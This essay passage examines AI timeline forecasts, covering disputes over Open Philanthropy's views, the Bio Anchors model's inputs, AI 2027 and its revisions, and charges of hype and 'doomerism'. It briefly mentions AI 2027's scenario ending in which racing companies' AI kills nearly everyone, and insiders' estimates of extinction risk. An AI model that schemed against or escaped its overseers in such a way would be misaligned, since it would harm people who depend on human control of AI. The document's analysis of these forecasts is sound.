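The most specific testimony about secrecy comes from one person who recalled a private talk in 2018. The hosts were roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. They said they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but they demanded confidentiality. The witness still felt bound by that demand and would not name the hosts or give details, but believed that this kind of secrecy explained a good deal about what Open Philanthropy appeared to think.

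The hosts had a strategic reason for not speaking openly. They worried that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. They expected people to believe them and act on it rather than ridicule them, but the effect on public discussion was the same as if they had kept quiet out of embarrassment.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied to Yudkowsky with better evidence of private opinion. In 2017 he had asked well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to civilization, to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date, without seeing one another's curves. Eight people's median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with an overall median of 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy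 had timelines of ten to twenty years at the time, and that people around the organization generally expected AI sooner than Cotra later forecast in her report.

Ord offered these figures to refute the claim that Oxford's effective altruists had long timelines, and they do refute it for 2017. But they are also some evidence against the claim that nobody was holding back. Three years before Cotra published a median of about 2050, eight people from one institute in the same movement had privately given estimates centered on 2034. That is a small group, and their definition of AGI was probably easier to meet than her definition of transformative AI, but the gap is in the direction Yudkowsky's theory predicts.

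The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that information cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were. He was replying online to someone who objected to calling forecasts of twenty years or more "long", and who worried that doing so would make a radical view sound like a consensus and start a cascade toward early dates. Kokotajlo had polled readers of one of his posts on their "inside views", meaning what their own reasoning implied, and their "all things considered" views, which also take account of what other people think. The inside-view timelines were notably shorter. He added that there was "more of a stigma" against short timelines, and that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their arguments, because they thought the information was dangerous.

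Kokotajlo called the poll a "weak piece of evidence", which seems right. Readers of a post by someone known for short timelines probably had shorter timelines than most people, and anyone with an unusual view who defers at all will move toward the more common one. Comparing the two kinds of answer shows that people deferred, but not whether the people they deferred to were well informed.

### Colleagues' replies

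Several people who had worked with Open Philanthropy accepted Yudkowsky's description of its views but not his explanation. A researcher formerly at CHAI, a Berkeley center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that in 2020 one could fairly attribute to the funder a median timeline of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher recalled being frustrated by, and arguing about, an Open Philanthropy staff member's refusal to share an opinion on some question because they didn't want grantees to adjust their own opinions to match the funder's. The researcher added that people had deferred to Open Philanthropy a lot, though more because they thought its staff reasoned well than because it had money, and that Yudkowsky's own followers deferred to him in much the same way.

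It is harder to flatter a funder that hides its opinions, but grantees could still read Cotra's report. Another commentator thought Open Philanthropy left people guessing what it wanted because it often didn't explain why it made or refused grants, and that this can make people more cautious. The commentator compared it to people complimenting a dictator's clothes without being asked. No one in these exchanges named a researcher who had lost a grant for predicting that human-level AI would arrive early.

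Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed the claim about funding. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at cases in which AI came within thirty years and the risk was above 10%. Staff thought they could do more good in those cases, and many also considered them likely. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as an example. Shlegeris's argument is a strong one against Yudkowsky's account, because a median forecast is a poor guide to what an organization should do. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AI within twenty years can reasonably spend nearly the whole budget preparing for it. Yudkowsky replied that researchers funded "just in case" tend to write papers that do more harm than good, and that they know where their money comes from. He had no estimate of how much each factor contributed to the harm.

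He also suggested that a grant-maker could hire superforecasters and get the low numbers it wanted, such as their tiny probability of an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The superforecasters' other answers don't fit this suggestion. In a 2020 report, Cotra expected a company to spend $1 billion on training one system by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted much faster progress.

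The timing of Davidson's report also looked suspicious, because it came out two months after ChatGPT and gave an earlier median than Cotra's. But someone who helped build the model wrote that its basic argument was in place by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared.

Muehlhauser, who by then oversaw grants for AI governance and policy, had answered a similar accusation, speaking for himself. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed less because of social effects on what they said than because they disagreed about how confident a person could be about poorly understood technology. He was discussing whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so his denial doesn't bear directly on dates. He said his own reasoning had led him since 2010 to think it probably would, under anything like current conditions, but his overall view was more agnostic, partly because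 he gave weight to what many others thought. This is the same distinction as in Kokotajlo's poll. Muehlhauser can be entirely candid and still have absorbed a bias from the people he defers to, though he may equally have been right to listen to them.

### Faulty inputs

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander looked for the mistake that had made Cotra's date so late. He used a review by John Crox, who had compared the model's assumptions with measurements from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had predicted the growth in data center spending fairly well but had greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. She expected "effective computation", which counts both more computing and better use of it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew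 10.7-fold. With the measured rates, Davidson's version of the model gives a median of 2030.

A simplified calculation shows how much each assumption matters. If a transformative system needs 3 × 10^34 operations, the table's figure for medium-length tasks, effective computation must grow by a factor of 3 × 10^11 from GPT-3's 10^23. If it multiplies by g each year, that takes ln(3 × 10^11) ÷ ln(g), or about 26.4 ÷ ln(g), years.

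| Assumption | Yearly growth | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 2041 |
| Her rates, with algorithms improving as fast as her main source had measured | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Her rates, with algorithms improving as fast as they really did | 8.3-fold | 2032 |
| All rates as measured | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

(The first date is earlier than the report's median because the full model also gave weight to analogies that demand far more computation, and did not let spending grow so fast forever.)

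Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match an image-recognition program from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She thought progress toward a transformative system would be slower, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. Social pressure could have influenced this judgment, but the adjustment accounts for only three or four of the ten years between the first date and the last. Most of the rest reflects how much faster algorithms improved than the study had found. Cotra had also written that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and expected many readers to change it, which makes it less likely that she was protecting a conclusion.

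A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the inputs might not have mattered. If social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, Cotra would have adjusted some other number until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that studying the model had made him believe this less, since she had only one usable study of algorithms and nearly everything else was about right. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision had shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways. Kokotajlo's experience supports this. He replaced the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030.

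The model was evidently flexible enough for a bias to enter unnoticed, but that doesn't show that one did, or that it came from fear of ridicule. The commenter conceded that the theory was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Yudkowsky's version is also hard to falsify, because almost any date could be the weighted average of the expressions on other people's faces if nobody specifies whose faces count, or how much.

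Cotra discussed these pressures when she revised her forecast in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. She suspected that she was moving too slowly toward early dates, because a large change would make her previous judgment look less reasonable. But she also saw pressure to move toward them. Most of her friends felt in their gut that AI was coming soon, and for two years critics had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. Economists and most machine-learning researchers would have said her dates were too early, but she noticed that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been.

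Some critics think Alexander is too kind to the method itself. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary analogy took place in tiny worms called nematodes. It compares Alexander's argument that the extreme analogies roughly cancel out to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth that allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens. The average may look sensible, but one would wonder about the rest of the forecast. A commenter on the same post adds that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report and sincerely receive a conclusion "that doesn't shock the bureaucracy", which explains why a weak argument might be easily accepted. However, Kokotajlo's 2030 forecast came from the same spreadsheet, and he considered Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines.

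### If the early dates fail too

Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Yudkowsky was judging Cotra too soon. Prominent people in AI companies and the safety community had predicted AGI by about 2027, and if they turn out to be far too early, the participant wrote, Cotra deserves some credit for pushing the other way. The participant also inferred from two half-joking hints that Yudkowsky's own median was between 2028 and 2030. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. With that median, Yudkowsky's forecast will look better than Cotra's if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before 2037, and worse if later.

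Yudkowsky answered that "I don't know" is a better forecast than a wrong one. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. This is consistent, but it makes him harder to prove wrong. Cotra gave probabilities for particular years and explained her reasoning, so readers could find her mistake about algorithms, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against Yudkowsky's joke about kindergarten.

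Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI, doubted that her date was wrong. He reminded Yudkowsky that transformative AI meant economic growth of 20% or 30% a year, and that most economists would find even 6% implausible this century. At the end of 2025, his own median forecast for transformative AI was around 2045.

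## AI 2027 and the charge of hype

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had used Cotra's spreadsheet to get a median of about 2030, joined OpenAI in 2022 and later left over safety concerns. On April 3, 2025, his small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. AI 2027 brought a very short timeline to far more readers than Legg's blog or Cotra's report had, and critics called such forecasts hype.

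### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed Cotra's model, rewrote the text to make it more readable. His other co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard kept by the research organization RAND, Thomas Larsen, formerly of Yudkowsky's institute, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the companies slow down and things go better.

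The scenario gives dates for four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human engineer in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of AI research, to the same standard | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
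| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 used two versions of a timeline model to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research problems, then added time to close the gaps between solving such problems and doing an engineer's job. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

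For the later milestones, AI 2027 estimates how long each step would take if only people worked on the software, and shortens that time to allow for help from AI. If a step would take people four years and AI makes the work ten times faster, it takes about five months. By September 2027 in the story, AI has made progress in algorithms fifty times faster, so OpenBrain makes roughly a year's progress every week. AI 2027 says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower than in the story.

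A footnote on the first page of *AI 2027* explained that the scenario showed roughly the team's mode, or most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. They did not forecast that all this would happen in 2027, since someone can consider 2027 likelier than any other year and still give it only a one-in-five chance. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 for AGI, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The year in the title came from an earlier stage of the project. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in January 2024.

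Lifland also described a trade-off between detail and plausibility, since a vague story is more likely to come true but gives readers less to examine. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of happening as written.

### Readers and critics

The scenario quickly found an audience. Within two weeks, Kokotajlo and Lifland were discussing it in a legal-affairs podcast episode, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). In May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo under the headline *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, while remarking that nobody has a crystal ball. By September 2026, Kokotajlo was testifying before a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

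The most detailed criticism came from a blogger who worked through the timeline model and concluded that its forecasts were bad. One of the main complaints concerned its assumption that growth might be faster than exponential, with each doubling in task length taking less time than the one before.

Suppose, for example, that AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of task it can do doubles every six months. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes eleven doublings, or five and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches 2,000 hours in under three and a half years, and the length becomes infinite after five. The first two doublings take 12 months on one assumption and 11.4 on the other, so a forecaster can hardly tell them apart using early measurements and has to choose between them on other grounds. The critic thought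 AI 2027 did so on poor grounds.

The authors accepted several of the points. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not closely match their model's typical output, withdrew one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and said it was plausible that the set of research problems should not have been in the model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

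Some people sympathetic to AI 2027 objected that the critic's title, which called the forecasts "bad", attacked the scenario's standing more than its reasoning. A participant in the discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* thought this objection was unfair, since the scenario was plainly written to raise its own standing. The critic had in any case done the work of analyzing the forecasts.

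Another blogger, SE Gyges, made a charge closer to one of hype. In *AI 2027 Response Followup*, Gyges argued that Kokotajlo had spent years thinking about how OpenAI could win a race, and that this way of thinking produces both OpenAI's pitch to investors and the scenario. A reader answered that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, and that *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors hope the story does not come true. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Gyges replied that leaving the company shows a serious disagreement with it, but not that Kokotajlo had dropped its other assumptions. This is a reasonable point about where the assumptions came from, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

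### The title

In the 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy's timelines, Yudkowsky said he had shaken his head at the title *AI 2027*. He thought it gave up "credibility come 2027" for a short-term gain, that this harmed more cooperative people, and that its authors were posing as prophets. He had not complained earlier because he didn't expect it to have any effect.

Kokotajlo was surprised, because the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky conceded that his silence might have been a mistake. Kokotajlo had proposed "What 2027 Looks Like", modelled on his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had held up well. His third choice was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and in hindsight he thought it was the only alternative that would have been better. Colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short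 and contain the year.

Others defended the title. One participant doubted that any of the alternatives would have drawn as much attention. Another thought that nobody would criticize the authors for the title if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that if it wasn't, "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism. A third pointed out that very little of the text describes superintelligence, so Kokotajlo's third choice would have been less accurate. Another reader was uneasy and felt that the title somehow went along with hype, but couldn't quite say what was wrong.

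Nobody has measured how many readers the year in AI 2027's title attracted, but the harm it did is easier to see. Readers will take a date in a title as a prediction, whatever the first footnote says. Even a friendly reader who was checking the scenario's accuracy confused its mode and median. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, AI 2027 added a note near the top of the page saying that its authors did not know when AGI would arrive.

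### The retreat to 2030

By then their forecasts had moved later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that the two main forecasters gave over the years:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
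| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

At the end of December 2025, the team released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). Its forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

News outlets treated the change as a retreat. A Guardian story, also published in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) ran under a headline about a leading "doomsayer" rethinking the end of humanity. The Independent, however, quoted Kokotajlo's own summary, that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that the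 team's timelines had always been longer than 2027.

The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one. This made the shift look bigger than it was, since Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Some reporters had also mistaken the default dates on the new model's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The complaint is correct, but the project was in a weak position to blame journalists for focusing on 2027, because it had put that year in the title and, as it admitted, had not reported its old medians very prominently.

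*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with actual events. It estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

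A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, thought this was too generous. AI's speedup of research had reached only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted, by its authors' own estimate. The 65% relied mostly on benchmark scores, data center construction and other figures that are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the authors answered that the leading companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Both have a point, because revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which was the part furthest behind in February.

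### The return to 2027

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data showing that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months. The other was Kokotajlo's judgment that a company could do without human programmers once an AI could handle one-year tasks. He had previously assumed three-year tasks, but lowered the figure because a new Anthropic model impressed him so much. At one doubling every four months, that change takes about six months off the forecast, roughly a third of the total shift.

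The team acknowledged how much depended on such judgments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what length of task would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. The team began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers instead, and its forecasts became slightly earlier.

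The largest change came on November 10, 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone was making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) said this put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

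Everyone who wrote the update now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided that companies did not deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. This milestone is closer in meaning to human-level AI, though unlike HLMI it leaves out manual work.

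They checked the result with several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. These methods don't depend on METR's 80%, but several use figures from Anthropic, so they aren't fully independent. The authors called their analysis of why the old model had failed highly preliminary.

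METR's estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. At 1.1, AI would contribute a speedup of only 8%, and the scenario would not be ahead of schedule. METR introduced the 80% with the words "We guess". The public version of its report also leaves out the evidence for an important claim, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. So although METR has no AI models to sell, outsiders can't fully check the forecast.

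Press coverage changed direction along with the forecast. Nine days after the update, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The team's forecast had moved from 2028 to 2030 and back to 2027 in nineteen months. Honest forecasters change their minds in both directions as evidence comes in, but swings this large suggest that readers shouldn't rely heavily on any particular year.

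### The case for calling it hype

Calling a forecast hype means claiming that it is inflated and that somebody gains from inflating it. Critics have plenty of evidence that somebody gains. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, an AFP report from the week before *AI 2027* came out, observed that predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings serve this purpose, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone dependent on it.

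In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and turns them into warnings. A 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, similarly argues that warnings about human extinction portray flawed systems as all-powerful, encourage talk of an arms race with China, and end up promoting the industry they are supposed to restrain.

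*AI 2027* is a plausible target for the charge of hype. It opens by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted AGI within five years, and warns readers against dismissing this as "just hype". The team gained influence from it, and at least one member had a financial interest in the industry. The AI 2027 website discloses that Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions the fund's early investment in Anthropic as a practical example of successful forecasting. People who fear AI may invest in AI companies because they expect AGI soon, but they still profit if others come to believe them.

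Another complaint is that AGI has no agreed meaning. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender collect examples. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no pithy definition, and OpenAI and Microsoft set the standard at $100 billion in profit in an agreement that leaked. If the word can mean any of these, a company can announce that AGI is near, or has arrived, whenever that suits it.

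Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) develop the point for researchers in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that a shared word gives people the impression that they agree about where the field is going. Vague goals also lead to experiments that can't fail, because almost any result can be described afterward as progress toward AGI. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and to take responsibility for helping the public tell hype from reality. Their paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, so opposition to AGI as a goal was quite respectable in 2025. They also cite the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning, partly because of gatekeeping against unpopular ideas, as an example of how fields choose goals for bad reasons. Krueger and Legg could have cited the same history to defend themselves.

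Finally, critics say that talk about AGI draws attention and money away from existing problems. Hanna and Bender call such talk a cover for abandoning the social contract. They cite the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who has said that AGI will solve climate change, so its energy use is not a worry. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Kersting was far more concerned about discrimination by systems already in use than about machines that escape control.

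### What the AAAI survey found

Critics often cite the 2025 report of a panel convened by the AAAI, the association that Nilsson once led. The panel's survey partly supports them. Seventy-six percent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, 79% said that the public has an unrealistic view of what AI can do. Ninety percent thought this misperception was holding back research, and 74% said that hype was driving research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

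The panel had 24 members. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents worked in universities. Respondents could skip topics, and only 31% answered the questions about robots and other AI with a body, so the figures on hype may come from a fraction of the 475. None of the questions asked for a date, and someone can think the public overestimates today's chatbots and still expect AGI by 2030. AFP cited the survey in an article about academics who regard the companies' claims as marketing, but respondents' doubts about scaling don't show what they think of the companies' motives.

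The AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety is more sympathetic to forecasters than are the critics who cite the panel's survey. It explains that the AI winters taught researchers to avoid speculating about the future, and that philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. It also describes the suspicion that companies emphasize extreme outcomes to make their work seem important and to distract from harms they are already causing. But the chapter adds that one can reasonably wonder whether a company benefits from the story that its technology will end humanity.

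### Motive and evidence

A forecaster's motive can affect how much weight their word deserves when there is nothing else to go on, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. If company heads would say so 95% of the time when it is near and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing one say it should raise the reader's estimate only to 34%. If an outside forecaster would say so 60% of the time when AGI is near and 20% when it isn't, the same statement should raise the estimate to 56%.

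So readers are right to discount what Altman says about AGI, but the discount can only take them back toward the 30% they started with. His interest in selling AI doesn't justify concluding that AGI must be far off.

*AI 2027* should also be discounted less, because its team was not selling AI. The team's organization is a nonprofit that depends on donations and grants, including $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. The team published later dates in 2025, when doing so brought mockery, and in November 2026 it used its earlier dates to argue for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, an argument unlikely to help a company raise money. Vollmer's fund is a conflict of interest, and an organization that warns of a danger may find it harder to raise donations once the danger recedes. These are reasons to check the team's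 work. The team published its model so that others could check it, and a blogger who did found real mistakes.

Self-selection may also explain why people at AI companies give earlier dates than academics do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested to AFP that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, executives would sincerely believe what they say but would still be a biased sample.

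The complaint about definitions is strong against statements such as Altman's that the world has entered the age of AGI. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, which describes what a system at each milestone can do. By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if it fails, a slowdown could be offered as the excuse, and people could argue for years about whether there was one.

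Whether talk of AGI is a distraction depends partly on whether the forecasts are right. Politicians who prepare for AI to do most AI research within two years are not wasting their time if that happens, but if it doesn't, they may be neglecting people whom existing systems treat unfairly. The charge therefore doesn't show that the early dates are wrong, because it makes most sense to someone who already thinks they are. The AI Now Institute also doesn't measure whether warnings of extinction have increased the use of AI, and such an increase wouldn't show when AGI will arrive.

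Critics have also made testable claims about AI itself. In June 2025, Hanna and Bender argued that talk of AGI misleads people into expecting a program that predicts words to be capable of "doing science autonomously", among other things. The AI Now Institute cited scholars who hold that large models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Even allowing for the dispute over credit, that result is very hard to describe as a remix. Hanna and Bender were at least engaging with the evidence, but in this case it now contradicts them. The objection about the 17% was also based on evidence and was a good one, though METR's findings have since weakened it.

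Calling a forecast "hype" stigmatizes it when people use the label instead of checking the forecast's support. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask what problems the speaker is "interested in papering over". A reader who follows this advice will treat a careful forecast like a sales pitch, without looking at the support for either.

The blogger Alex Wennerberg describes a recent example in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), published the day after the November update. At a book event, he asked the technology critic Paris Marx why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centers have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed at the question. Marx has written that stories of an AI apocalypse are science fiction that hypes AI companies' products.

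Wennerberg thinks the forecasters are sincere, but he finds them hard to believe because they are so calm. If he expected a 10% to 50% chance of extinction within a year, he writes, he would be out of his mind, not "making pretty charts about it". He suspects that some of them secretly enjoy the prospect. He says he won't evaluate whether they are right. The team's tone has no bearing on whether METR's 1.9 is correct, but it may well explain why the public doesn't listen. A more frightened tone would probably have brought a different complaint, since people who sound alarmed about AI are easily called hysterical.

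## The "doomer" label in Washington and the press, 2025–2026

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who warn that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. For years, mostly people who followed AI closely used it. In 2025 and 2026, White House officials, investors and columnists adopted it, and they often conflated forecasts of fast progress with forecasts of disaster.

### The dispute of 2025

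In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said that companies like Anthropic had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded at a technology fair in Paris the next month, saying, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says." Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. He also argued that companies tend to hire more people when they become more productive.

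Amodei was predicting rapid progress, since AI would have to be able to do much of a junior analyst's work within five years. His forecast was gloomy about jobs but did not concern extinction, and in the same interview he imagined AI curing cancer and the economy growing by 10% a year.

A harsher attack followed in October, after Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied in a statement that there had been "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions,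 and pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups would want the rules to apply to them. Anthropic might still have preferred rules that it already followed and larger competitors did not. Either way, its motive for supporting the law doesn't show whether Clark had good reason to be afraid.

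Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or that of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told Zeff that the allegations were an attempt to intimidate critics.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit in private that they are afraid.

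Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that evening that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

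Coxon was describing self-censorship, which he was in a position to see after about three years at the two companies. He didn't name any of the executives. If he is right, they kept private how frightened they were, but they can't have been hiding the basic claim. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

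Others had resigned with similar warnings and attracted much less attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared views of their posts for Fortune. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was that Americans had turned against data centers in the meantime. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them quickly was not a good thing and 77% were worried about electricity prices, so people were receptive to a warning about the companies behind them.

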